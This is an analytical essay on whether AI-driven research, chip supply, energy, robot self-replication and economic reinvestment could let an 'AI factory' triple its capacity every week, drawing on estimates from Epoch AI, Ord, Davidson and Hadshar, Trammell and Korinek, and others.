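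That is much smaller than the usual estimate for the same period. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) used records of hundreds of past models to estimate a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues found that much of the gap closes if some innovations help more as training runs get larger. In their experiments, the Transformer was about 8 times as efficient as the LSTM at reaching a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. If the trend continues to the size of 2023 training runs, switching to an early form of Transformer gives a 352-fold gain. Developers also learned to divide computing power better between enlarging a model and training it on more text, which multiplies the gain by 3.7. Innovations that help equally at every size multiply it by only 2.6. The total is about 3,360-fold, a revision of the 6,930-fold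 gain mentioned earlier.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a long way, fitting the trend to runs starting at about 10^16 arithmetic operations and extending it to about 10^22. They acknowledge that better-tuned LSTMs might have narrowed the gap. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect in their historical records and judged it negligible. But computing budgets grew about fourfold a year throughout that period, so it is hard to separate the effect of better ideas from that of larger machines by fitting a statistical model to past systems. Controlled training runs can separate the two, at least at the sizes Gundlach and colleagues tested.

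Cunningham and colleagues summarise the findings as gains of about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold a year at the frontier. Tripling every week would require progress about 62 times as fast as the frontier rate, or about 140 times as fast as the small-scale rate.

The measured rate of efficiency growth also depends on which models are used for comparison. Suppose a company keeps training larger models of one modern type, a Transformer that activates only part of its network for each word. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at twice that of ordinary Transformers. All of the 63% growth comes from larger training runs rather than new ideas, so it would stop if the company stopped enlarging its runs.

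These results also weaken the case for small experiments. An algorithm that works best at large scale may look ordinary in a small test, or even worse than the one it would replace. Researchers who could run only small tests might discard it.

Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case with a simple model. Let A be the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power used for training. The conventional assumption is that capability equals A × T, so tripling A always triples capability. Their alternative is

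capability = min(A, T) × T

where min(A, T) means the smaller of the two. If A and T both start at 100, capability is 10,000. An AI factory that raises A to 300 without increasing T still has a capability of 10,000, because its training runs are too small to benefit from the better algorithms. If it later raises T to 300 as well, capability jumps to 90,000. The better algorithms were useful, but they had to wait for larger training runs.

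With a fixed stock of chips, the factory can increase T only by using more of them for training, which leaves fewer for running researchers and experiments, or by training for longer, which delays the next model.

Cunningham and colleagues also offer a counterargument to their own model. Researchers may have found algorithms that suit large machines because they expected machines to keep growing. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware would instead look for algorithms that suit small training runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. This is plausible, but no one has yet put large amounts of AI labour into that search, so nobody knows how much it would find.

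### Data and the parts that AI can't improve

A model also needs data to learn from, and researchers disagree about how much past progress came from better data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's view that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would mean that researchers with better algorithms but no new data would soon run short of improvements. They also cite Ho and colleagues' view that most algorithmic progress lets models learn from less data, in which case data probably won't hold AI back.

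Some data may be easier to expand than others. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text more carefully gives a one-time boost. But companies could keep producing practice tasks for later stages of training, and AI systems could help design them. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that much recent progress came from tasks whose answers a program can check. Progress may level off where no such check exists.

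Automated research could therefore make AI much better at programming and mathematics without improving it nearly as much at, say, managing a hospital. This would still keep the software loop going, because improving algorithms is mostly programming and mathematics. But the factory would add more capacity for research than for the work its customers pay for, so it would have less new revenue to spend on chips.

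Progress can also stall because AI improves only some parts of its own software. Suppose that half of a training budget pays for generating practice data and the other half for updating the model. If AI makes the practice data ten times cheaper, the total cost falls from 100 to 55, so overall efficiency rises 1.8-fold. If the data became free, efficiency would only double. Cunningham and colleagues write this as

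1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

where A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two parts. When AI improves only A₂, growth comes in a spurt that ends once nearly all the remaining cost is in the other part.

AI can triple overall efficiency only if the parts it can't improve make up less than a third of the original cost. Tripling it every week for ten weeks requires those parts to make up less than one part in 59,000 of the original cost.

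A spurt can also end because a part approaches its natural limit. If a program already uses half of a chip's theoretical speed, perfect programming can at most double its efficiency.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and less in designing new architectures, the basic structures of neural networks. Yet Gundlach and colleagues attribute 72% of the efficiency gains they could account for (on a logarithmic scale) to one architecture, the Transformer. AI may therefore first automate the kinds of research that have contributed relatively little to past progress.

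### Why rounds can't be ignored

Even with enough chips and data, each improvement takes time to feed back into research. Ord calls the time for one trip around this loop the generation time. Most equations for the software loop leave it out and treat each tiny gain as immediately available for finding the next. Ord compares the real process to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to travel back. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI research can last months.

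Suppose each round takes three months and adds the square of current capacity. Starting from 1, capacity grows to 2, 6, 42 and then 1,806 by the end of the year. In the corresponding continuous equation, capacity becomes infinite after three months. With fixed rounds, capacity still grows far faster than exponentially, but it stays finite because only a finite number of rounds fit before any date and each adds a finite amount.

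This example also shows why generation time differs from doubling time. Ord's formula for doubling time is

doubling time = generation time / log₂(capacity after the round / capacity before it)

In the four rounds above, capacity grows 2-fold, 3-fold, 7-fold and 43-fold, so the doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.9, 1.1 and about 0.6, while the generation time stays at three months. Even if the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero, capacity can't become infinite in a finite time unless the rounds themselves keep getting shorter.

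In Solomonoff's series, each round takes half as long as the previous one: two years, one year, half a year and so on. No round achieves more than the one before it, so capacity reaches infinity at year four only because infinitely many rounds fit into four years. The rounds also have to shorten fast enough. If they took a year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter of a year and so on, the total time would grow without limit and capacity would never reach infinity.

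If no round can take less than three months, Solomonoff's machine still takes 2 years, 1 year, half a year and a quarter of a year over its first four doublings. After that, its speed doubles every three months, so growth is exponential at a rate set by the shortest possible round. At year four it has 32 times its starting speed instead of infinite speed, and at year five it has 512 times.

Ord thinks a minimum of this kind is likely. He describes a plausible sequence in which growth accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential at a fast rate once the rounds can't get shorter, and levels off as the technology approaches its limits.

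His result rules out infinite growth but not tripling every week, which is fast but steady exponential growth. It also provides a way to check the claim of weekly tripling, because the length of a round determines how much each round has to achieve.

### What weekly tripling demands of each round

If each round takes w weeks, capacity has to grow by a factor of 3^w per round. The table shows the growth required for different kinds of improvement. Ord says that designing better scaffolding (the software that gives a model its tools and organises its work) can take seconds and that designing better pretraining takes months. The scaffolding row assumes an hour so that the AI has time to test each change. The fine-tuning rows are illustrative, because the time it takes to fine-tune a model (train an existing model further) depends on how much training it gets.

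| Time per round | Gain needed in each round | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.7% | New scaffolding, with a quick test |
| 1 day | 17% | Brief fine-tuning |
| 1 week | 3-fold | Longer fine-tuning |
| 1 month | about 120-fold | A short full retraining |
| 3 months | 1.6 million-fold | A long full retraining |

If every improvement has to wait for a three-month retraining, each round would have to multiply capacity about 1.6 million-fold to match weekly tripling. That is about 70 times the entire gain Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023, and about 470 times what Gundlach and colleagues could account for. With that delay, capacity won't triple weekly, however many researchers the factory runs.

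Overlapping the training runs wouldn't solve this. A company that started a new run each week could release a new model each week, but the AI that designed each model would still be three months older than that model. The company would also have to divide its chips among about thirteen runs at once.

To triple its research capacity every week by improving its scaffolding, an AI would need to gain about 0.7% every hour. One such gain is easy to imagine, but the AI would have to repeat it 168 times a week. Ord expects quick loops like this to run out of improvements soon, because they change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. If better scaffolding could raise capacity tenfold in total, tripling every week would reach that limit in about 15 days.

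Fine-tuning can change the model itself without starting again, so it probably has more room for improvement than scaffolding. But it still builds on the original training, and a new architecture normally requires a new model. A factory could fine-tune daily and retrain every few months. It would then triple weekly only as long as fine-tuning could still improve each retrained model enough. Over three months, fine-tuning and scaffolding together would again have to provide a 1.6 million-fold improvement.

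Retraining might also get faster. Eth and Davidson argue that AI progress could keep accelerating despite the need for new training runs, because more efficient algorithms would shorten the runs. Suppose the first retraining run takes 90 days, AI triples efficiency in every round, and the factory uses the whole gain to train an equally capable model in less time. The next three runs take 30, 10 and 3.3 days. If running the model also takes a third as much compute after each round, capacity has risen 27-fold by day 130.

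That schedule is optimistic because it assumes the AI finds another threefold gain each time, even when it has only a few days. It also assumes the factory uses each gain entirely to shorten runs, rather than to train more capable models. If the factory uses part of each gain for capability, so that each run takes 58% as long as the last, the runs take 90, 52, 30, 17 and 10 days. More than six months pass before a run takes less than a week.

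Shorter runs would also lose any benefit that depends on large training runs, since a run that takes a third of the time on the same chips does a third of the computation. In the model where capability equals min(A, T) × T, with A and T again starting at 100, capability falls to a ninth of its previous level if the factory triples A and cuts T to a third. Faster rounds are therefore most useful if the AI can find algorithms that work well in small training runs.

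Ord suggests that it may be a good idea to require leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Growth figures alone don't reveal how long each round of improvement takes. One company could triple its capacity every three months in a single round, while another could do so in about 90 daily rounds of 1.2% each. If both instead gained 17% per round, the company with daily rounds would triple its capacity every week, while the other would take nearly two years to triple once.

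## How fast chips, data centres and robots could multiply

An AI factory that has used up its quick software gains can still grow by adding chips. In this hardware loop, it sells some of its work and spends the money on more computing power, which then does more work. It can rent a few thousand chips within days. Getting millions more takes longer, because somebody has to make them, house them and supply them with electricity. Growing beyond that takes longer still, because somebody has to build new chip plants.

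### Renting chips that already exist

Renting chips is the fastest way to grow because the chips are already running in data centres. But a factory that uses a tenth of the world's AI chips can grow at most tenfold by renting the rest, which is about two triplings. If it tripled every week, it would run out of chips to rent in 15 days.

The largest AI companies are already close to that position. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. It had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022 used as a unit of computing power). The world had about 16 million if new chips take three months to enter service, or 12 million if they take six. OpenAI could have increased its computing power seven- to ninefold by renting all the rest.

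The real ceiling is lower, because many owners need their chips. Google and Meta own about a third of the total, and they use much of it for tasks such as choosing which posts and adverts people see. Rents also rise as companies compete for chips. The price of renting an H100 rose by around 30% in the months after November 2025, according to The Economist's *The supply-chain crunch taking a byte out of AI*, as customers who couldn't get newer chips turned to older ones. Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI were the most likely cause, and OpenAI's computing power was growing only about fourfold a year. A factory renting the rest of the world's chips within two weeks would push rents up much further.

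Higher rents might not stop it. If a chip costs $2 an hour to rent and does $20 of work in that hour, as in the 80,000 Hours example, the factory can pay five times the rent and still keep half of what it earns. It could outbid almost any customer with less productive software. But this would only move existing chips from one user to another, as happened when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that xAI had previously used.

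Even at today's pace, the leading AI companies could hold most of the world's AI computing power within a few years. Epoch AI imagines that the top two together start with 20% and quadruple their computing power every year while the world's total triples. They would have 40% of the total after two and a half years and about 80% after five. From then on, they could grow only as fast as the world's supply. To keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

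### Ordering new chips

Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI computing power has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which is the basis for the often-quoted claim that it doubles every seven months. That average includes the surge of 2023, when the computing power added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. If the total keeps growing at that rate, it will triple every 14 months and grow tenfold in two and a half years.

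The pace also depends on what the chips are used for. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that total computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, while capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold. The second measure counts how many requests a chip could serve at once when each involves a long text already held in the chip's memory. Such work depends not only on arithmetic but also on memory and communication between chips, both of which improved greatly in Nvidia's recent chips.

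Growth at 4.6-fold a year would triple capacity in under nine months, but it probably won't last. An article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), reports Epoch AI's estimates that Nvidia's GB300 can handle eight times as much agent work as the older H200, while the next generation can handle only about 2.2 times as much as the GB300. The index also measures theoretical capacity. In a check with one model, Kimi K3, the GB300 ran at about half the predicted rate.

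A single supplier can grow faster than this for a while. Broadcom, which helps make Google's TPU chips, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. It shipped about 65% more chips, and the rest of the gain came from the chips being more powerful. But TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all leading AI chips, including Google's and Nvidia's. When its factories are full, making more chips for one customer means making fewer for others.

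### Memory, wafers and electricity

In 2024 and 2025, AI companies were most often short of electricity for new data centres. By May 2026, they were more often short of chips, according to *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report by the Washington think tank CNAS. AI companies had previously got more chips by outbidding smartphone makers for production slots. Like renting, that method stops working once they have most of the slots.

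Epoch AI found that in 2025 four designers of AI chips bought over 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory by value, and used over 90% of the capacity for joining memory and processors into one package. High-bandwidth memory is the fast, stacked kind that AI chips need, and each gigabyte takes three to four times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The price of some ordinary memory rose more than 600% in 2025. The head of SK Hynix, one of three large producers, has said the memory shortage could last until 2030.

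The shortage of processors has a similar cause. TSMC's most heavily used lines for AI chips have run near or above full capacity since late 2025, partly because the company has postponed maintenance. A new plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer. Customers had reserved all the output of a planned fourth plant in Arizona before construction began.

Chip makers have also been reluctant to expand. TSMC and the main memory companies invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the success of ChatGPT, because earlier booms had left them with plants they couldn't fill. Repeated busts have reduced the number of significant memory producers from over 20 in the 1990s to three. TSMC has since become bolder, and Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch* reports that the company planned to spend up to $56 billion on expansion in 2026. A rich AI factory could remove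 the remaining fear of overbuilding by paying for new plants in advance, though they would still take years to build.

Electricity would become the main constraint again if chips multiplied quickly. AI data centres used about 29.6 gigawatts by late 2025, as much as New York State uses at peak demand, according to the Stanford figures in Business Today's *Hidden AI cost*. The chips took only 11.8 gigawatts, and the rest went on cooling, networking and other equipment. Tripling the number of chips four times would raise the total to about 2,400 gigawatts, 81 times as much. More efficient chips would help only a little within four weeks, since efficiency takes two to three years to double.

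### How delay slows growth

The growth identity assumes that money earned today becomes working capacity today. In reality, the factory paid for today's new chips T days ago, when it was smaller and earned less. If it grows steadily at rate g, its capacity at that time was e^(−gT) times what it is now. Ignoring wear, growth therefore satisfies

g = (s/P) · e^(−gT)

The growth rate appears on both sides of the equation because a fast-growing factory was much smaller when it placed the order. The table shows the resulting tripling times for two factories. Without any delay, one would triple in a week and the other in a year.

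| Delay before new capacity works | Would triple in 7 days | Would triple in 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 26 days | 1.1 years |
| 90 days | 50 days | 1.2 years |
| 1 year | 135 days | 1.8 years |
| 2 years | 230 days | 2.5 years |

A 90-day delay makes the faster factory take seven times as long to triple, but the slower one only about a quarter longer. With delays this long, a shorter payback time doesn't help much. With a one-year delay, a factory whose chips repaid their cost ten times as fast would triple in 84 days instead of 135. A factory with a 90-day delay could triple every week only if its chips paid for themselves in 0.4 seconds.

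The delay depends on what the factory is buying. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, took about three months to install new hardware in early 2025 but only weeks by the end of that year. So a factory that could buy chips from stock might triple in about 26 days, for as long as the stock lasted. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to *Yapay zekânın gücü 7 ayda ikiye katlanıyor*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Dünya. If growth depends on new chip plants, with delays of two to four years, the same factory takes between 230 and about 400 days to triple, even though each unit of capacity repays its cost in 6.4 days once it is running.

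A factory can rent chips while it waits for new ones, so its growth would probably start fast and slow down as quick sources of chips ran out. It could also borrow money to order chips earlier, which in principle could stop the delay from slowing its growth at all. But with a 90-day wait, a factory that meant to triple every week would have to order nearly 1.4 million times its present capacity, and find lenders who believed it would need that much.

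### More output from each chip

So far, twice as many chips have meant twice as much work. Epoch AI argues that twice as many chips could produce considerably more than that, because a company trains an AI model once and can then run as many copies as its chips allow. With twice the chips, it can run twice as many copies and also train a better model, so each copy produces more from the same amount of computation.

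The argument assumes that doubling the computing power used to run the model (I) doubles output. It also assumes that developers can trade this off against the computing power used to train the model (T). For instance, they can train a model less and let it make more attempts at each problem. If they divide T by some number x, they have to multiply I by x^c to keep output the same.

Taking x equal to T reduces the training term to 1 and raises the running term to I · T^c, with no change in output. Since output is proportional to the amount of running, it follows that

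output ∝ I · T^c

Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. If c is 1, a company that doubles its computing power for both training and running AI gets four times the output, so it can triple its output with only 1.73 times as many chips. With computing power doubling every nine months, output would then triple about every seven months instead of every 14.

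Epoch AI also describes an imaginary economy in which AI makes computer chips and uses all its output to make more. Half the chips train models and half run them. If c is 1 and everything starts at one unit, the stock of chips doubles after 1.05 units of time, and the next three doublings take 0.65, 0.43 and 0.30. Growth accelerates even though nobody discovers a better algorithm. But chips in this economy never wear out, new ones can be used immediately, and the ten-millionth AI worker is worth as much as the first.

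The exchange between training and running usually holds over only a few orders of magnitude, and output per computation can't rise forever, since producing a word takes at least some arithmetic. Increasing returns are therefore more plausible for the first few doublings than for a long series. A larger training run also yields nothing until it ends, so the gain from T arrives later than the gain from I. If the argument holds, a factory trying to triple its output every week would need fewer chips, but it would still have to add 73% more each week.

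### Robots that build robots

Humans currently build the data centres, power stations and chip plants. In Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar ask how fast physical production could grow if AI took over that work too. They expect this growth to start later than the software loop and to be slower at first, partly because robots take years to make in large numbers. The world had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots by 2025.

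In the first of the three stages in *The Industrial Explosion*, AI directs human workers. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and advise them as they work. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this would make workers about twice as productive, and that better management would make firms about three times as productive. Office workers who had lost their jobs to AI might move into manual work, doubling the number of manual workers. Davidson and Hadshar expect these changes together to produce a one-time gain of roughly tenfold within a few years.

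The last of those factors looks too high. Manual workers already far outnumber office workers worldwide, so retraining office workers couldn't double the manual workforce. Without that factor, the gain is sixfold. But the first factor may be too low, because it is based on the assumption that ability follows a bell curve. In one cited study, a worker one standard deviation above the average produces twice as much as the median worker, and one three standard deviations above produces 25 times as much.

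Robots replace the human workers in the second stage. A network of factories, rather than any single robot, would copy itself by making the parts for the machines that make the parts for more factories. The authors use two methods to estimate how long this network would take to double, assuming today's physical technology and abundant AI to run it.

- **From factories.** US manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. At that rate, the equipment takes about two years to produce its own value. Robots would also cost something to run, and complex factories take time to build, but automated factories could operate day and night. Better management by AI might shorten the time by a factor of two to four, which brings it to a year or less.
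- **From robots.** An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works around the clock and is twice as productive would do $240,000 of work. If it costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. But that price assumes the robot's maker can spread the cost of a factory over ten years. When robots double every few months, new factories have to pay for themselves in that time too. Allowing for this gives one to two years, and removing the cost of human engineers and managers brings it back to about one.

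The first calculation treats payback time as doubling time, which makes its growth estimate too slow. If the factories reinvest continuously, as in the growth identity, a two-year payback gives a doubling in 1.4 years. But the calculation assumes that everything manufacturers produce, including food and clothing, could become new factories, which makes the estimate too fast. *The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids that second error and still estimates a doubling time of about a year.

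Davidson and Hadshar's main text suggests a first doubling on the order of a year, but their appendix ends with "a few years". The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each had periods of doubling about every two years. A one-year doubling, which would triple capacity in 19 months, would be only about twice as fast as the fastest of these.

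Raw materials could slow this down, because a sudden rise in demand for copper or steel would raise prices long before anyone could open new mines. Davidson and Hadshar reply that shortages have never capped economic growth, since people have used materials more efficiently, found substitutes or mined more. But for most of history, the food supply did limit population. Modern economies have also avoided such a cap while growing only a few per cent a year, which left time to open new mines. An economy that doubled every year would have much less time to adjust.

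### How quickly robot growth could accelerate

If robots become cheaper as people make more of them, each doubling of the number of robots takes less time than the last. When robots cost half as much, the same output buys twice as many, and their growth rate doubles. Davidson and Hadshar estimate this effect from experience curves, which relate the cost of a product to how much of it an industry has made.

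Published studies find that costs halve after production doubles 1 to 2.5 times for hardware, 2 to 10 times for energy technologies and about 3 times for the whole economy. Computer chips are an exception at 0.2 doublings, but that figure counts doublings of research spending, not of the number of chips produced. The only estimate for robots is one doubling, from the investment firm ARK Invest, which hasn't published its data. Davidson and Hadshar settle on a range of 1 to 5 doublings.

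The next table starts with robots whose number would double in a year and shows how much it has to grow before it triples every week. It assumes that costs fall smoothly and that nothing else slows growth.

| Doublings of robots needed to halve their cost | Growth in number before weekly tripling | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83-fold | 1.4 years |
| 3 | 560,000-fold | 4.3 years |
| 5 | 3.8 billion-fold | 7.1 years |

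Davidson and Hadshar use energy to estimate how many robots the Earth could support. If robots used as little energy as a human body, 5% of the sunlight reaching the planet could power about 100 trillion of them, a billion times as many as people had made by 2025. The middle row of the table fits within that limit but the bottom row doesn't, though the robots would come close to the bottom row's growth, with a fastest tripling time of about nine days.

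But counting from 100,000 humanoid robots overstates the room for growth. Those robots can't reproduce without today's mines, power stations and factories, which already use a great deal of energy and have to multiply too. Davidson and Hadshar say that world energy use could rise 1,000- to 10,000-fold. If industry as a whole can grow only that much, and costs halve every three doublings, its growth rate rises 10- to 22-fold and the fastest tripling takes 27 to 58 days. Weekly tripling would still be possible if costs halved with every doubling.

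### Doubling in days

The third stage is nanotechnology, meaning machines that build things at the scale of atoms and molecules. Small things can reproduce faster than large ones, partly because they have more surface area for their weight and so absorb materials more quickly. Some bacteria double in hours, but they are too simple to follow complicated instructions.

Davidson and Hadshar therefore look at animals with brains. A fruit fly becomes an adult in seven days at 29°C, and a female can then lay up to 100 eggs a day. Two flies could become 202 adults in eight days, doubling roughly every day. Rats, which are stronger and more intelligent, can double their numbers in about six weeks. They conclude that robot numbers might eventually double in days or weeks, and treat this as an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply.

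Animals probably don't set an upper limit. Evolution never selected them for building an industrial economy as fast as possible, so engineers might do better. But a robot factory could also be slower than flies, because it has to collect its own energy and refine its own materials, whereas flies and rats eat food that plants have already made. The two animals also lead to different conclusions about weekly tripling, because at the rats' pace capacity would triple only every nine and a half weeks.

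A factory that runs on sunlight can't grow faster than its solar panels can replace the energy used to make them. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* calls the time this replacement takes the energy payback time. A panel that takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day replaces that energy in ten days. Real panels take much longer, about 1.1 years in northern Europe and 0.9 in the south, according to the *Photovoltaics Report* from Fraunhofer ISE, a German solar research institute. For a typical Chinese-made panel, the range is 161 days in India to 518 in Canada, according to pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021).

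Even if all the electricity from the Indian panels went into making more panels, their number would triple only every 176 days. Tripling in a week would require an energy payback time of 6.4 days, about 25 times shorter than theirs. In both cases, no electricity would be left for the chips, the robots or the rest of the factory. The factory could draw on existing power stations at first, but these are limited in number, as rented chips are.

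No law of physics requires solar collectors to take months to generate the energy used to make them. Duckweed, a tiny floating plant, can double in about two days on sunlight. Future panels might need far less material, and fusion power might replace them. The estimate of a one-year doubling assumes present-day technology and is roughly consistent with today's panels. Doubling in days would require energy technology that nobody has built.

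## Economic models that join research and reinvestment

A company that improves its software can sell more work, spend the revenue on chips and use the chips to train better software. The software and hardware loops then strengthen each other, and together they may sustain growth even if neither could alone. Economists have modeled this whole cycle, in which AI raises output, output pays for computing power and research, and both raise AI capability.

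Most of these models describe the yearly output of a country or the world. Economists who write about AI usually call growth "explosive" once world output rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times its usual pace. At 30% a year, output triples in 4.2 years, so an economy growing explosively could take over 200 times as long to triple as an AI factory that triples every week.

### When machines become cheaper than workers

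Robin Hanson built an early model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001). In it, intelligent machines at first cost so much that they do only the jobs where they have the greatest advantage over people, but later they do most jobs. Erdil and Besiroglu report in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023) that output in Hanson's model grows by 4.3% a year before this change and by about 40% a year after it, roughly as fast as computing capacity improves. At 40% a year, output triples in a little over three years.

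The change doesn't depend on machines getting cheaper. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, apply Hanson's reasoning to a robot that can do any job but always costs the same. As the economy gets richer, wages rise, and eventually a robot is worth building. In their model this happens when

cost of a robot < capital per worker × (labour's share of income / capital's share)

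Erdil and Besiroglu's figures for the United States are $70 trillion of capital, 165 million workers and a labour share of 70%. That is $424,000 of capital per worker, so a robot that could replace the average worker would already be worth building at any price below about $990,000. If capital per worker grew by 2% a year, even an $8 million robot would become worthwhile in about a century. (The formula ignores differences in running costs and wear.)

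### Automating one task at a time

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones treat AI as the latest stage of a long history of automation. In their model, output requires many different tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people, and doing more of one task only partly makes up for a shortage of another.

In this model, automation mostly makes labour more productive, because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, halving the number of human tasks has the same effect as quadrupling the workforce. If the list of human tasks shrinks by 1% a year, effective labour grows by 2% a year. Rich countries have grown at about that rate since the Industrial Revolution, so steady automation needn't make growth accelerate.

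Acceleration becomes possible when machines also do research. Suppose that 1% more capital raises output by α per cent. A 1% improvement in technology then raises output by 1% at first, and by 1/(1−α) per cent once the extra output has paid for more capital. With α at one third, that is 1.5%. If machines do all the research and their number grows in line with output, growth accelerates when

r + α > 1

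Here r is the return to research for technology in the whole economy. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate of about one third, far below the estimates for AI software. Capital's share of income is also about one third, so the sum is two thirds. Automating research alone therefore wouldn't make growth accelerate. Capital's share in production would also have to rise to two thirds. Erdil and Besiroglu reach almost the same threshold, 68%.

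Automating research could even slow growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones give an example in which an invention takes two stages of work and AI speeds up only one of them. Each inventor then loses their monopoly to the next one sooner, so firms invest less in the other stage, and growth falls even though the technology would allow it to rise.

### Machines that build machines

Economies with machines that can replace workers grow faster even if technology does not improve. Trammell and Korinek start with the simplest case, in which each machine can build A machines a year. A therefore replaces 1/P in the growth identity, and the number of machines grows at sA − d, where s is now the share of output that people save.

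Suppose a machine can build half a machine a year and 5% of machines wear out each year. Saving 20% of output gives growth of 5% a year, and saving 80% gives 35%. In today's economy, saving much more would raise growth only for a while, because the extra machines would soon lack workers to run them.

If research also raises A, growth becomes faster than exponential. Trammell and Korinek describe robots that double in number in the first year and triple in the second.

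Trammell and Korinek find the case for faster growth much stronger when AI automates production than when it automates only research. If r is one third and the population grows by 1% a year, automating research raises long-run technological growth from about 0.33% to 0.5% a year. Technology could still advance in a rapid burst at the start. If AI software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. This capacity has been doubling about every ten months. Trammell and Korinek point out that such a burst might last long enough to produce the machines that automate everything else.

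The number of machines can also grow much faster than consumption. Suppose machines can build other machines without human help, but consumer services still need human workers, and 1% more machines raises the output of those services by a third of a per cent. If the number of machines triples in a year, consumption rises by only 44%. Household spending statistics would therefore badly understate how fast machine-building was growing.

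Scarce land and minerals would slow growth without necessarily stopping it. Natural resources earn less than 5% of world income. If they kept a 5% share while machines did everything else, Trammell and Korinek's model gives long-run growth of 20 times the rate of technological progress, compared with 1.5 times when capital's share is one third. Technological progress of 1% a year would produce growth of 20% a year, which triples output in about six years. The share of income saved doesn't affect that long-run rate, because each extra machine has less land to work with. Saving more speeds up growth only until the economy reaches its new growth path.

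### How cheap an AI worker would have to be

Erdil and Besiroglu examine how cheap AI must be for output to grow by 30% a year without any new technology. In their model, output comes from ordinary capital and from workers, who may be people or AI systems. A share s of output pays for more of both. Growth exceeds 30% if

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

The cost estimate assumes that AI matches the average American worker and needs as much computation as a human brain, with a best guess of about 10^15 operations a second. At the hardware prices of the time, that came to about $15,000 per AI worker. The formula then requires a saving share of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country.

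If an AI worker costs $15,000, the formula gives a yearly growth rate of about 1.5 times s. An economy that saved 40% would grow by 60% a year, and one that saved everything would triple in just under nine months. But a high estimate of the brain's computation is ten times the best guess, which would raise the cost of an AI worker to $150,000. Even an economy that saved everything would then only just reach 30% growth a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the price of computation halves about every two and a half years, which would make up the difference in about eight years.

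The $15,000 figure leaves out robot bodies, which manual work would require. It also relies on the price of chips staying the same while the whole economy tries to buy them. The shortages of 2026 show that the price can rise even when demand comes from only a few companies.

### Weak links

Charles Jones's work on "weak links" provides a different objection. A weak link is a task that limits total output however well the other tasks go. For example, a company with unlimited free engineering still can't open a plant until somebody approves the site. If people still have to do some tasks, their speed may limit output.

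Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how much output would rise if AI did some tasks in unlimited amounts and people still had to do the rest. The table uses their formula with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, which is within the range they cite for capital and labour. The last column shows the results if people can't move out of the jobs that AI has taken over.

| Share of tasks that still need people | Rise in output if people move to those tasks | Rise in output if they can't |
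|---|---|---|
| 98% | 1.04-fold | 1.02-fold |
| 50% | 4-fold | 2-fold |
| 25% | 16-fold | 4-fold |
| 10% | 100-fold | 10-fold |

If AI automated only 2% of tasks, perfectly and at no cost, output would rise by about 4%, so spectacular progress in one field, such as programming, can have little effect on the whole economy. If it automated 90% of tasks, however, output would rise a hundredfold, and growth would average more than 30% a year if the change took less than about 17 years. Weak links limit output, but the limit may be high enough to allow a long period of very fast growth.

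Much of the gain in the table depends on people changing jobs. If accountants can't become nurses or electricians, automating 90% of tasks raises output tenfold instead of a hundredfold. Retraining takes years, so in the short run the last column is probably more realistic.

Erdil and Besiroglu consider this their weakest argument for explosive growth. They see no obvious reason why the share of tasks done by humans should fall below 25%, and the supply of AI labor wouldn't be unlimited. They estimate that all the computing hardware in the world at the time could run at most 100 million simulated workers. If AI added at most nine times the human effort on each task, output could rise no more than tenfold, even with full automation.

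People also keep inventing new kinds of work, which might create new weak links. Trammell and Korinek reply that people have a limited set of mental and physical abilities, and that machines with all of them could do the new work too. The exceptions are jobs in which customers want a human being, perhaps in childcare, sport or religious services. These jobs could hold back consumption, but an AI factory that only made more chips wouldn't need them.

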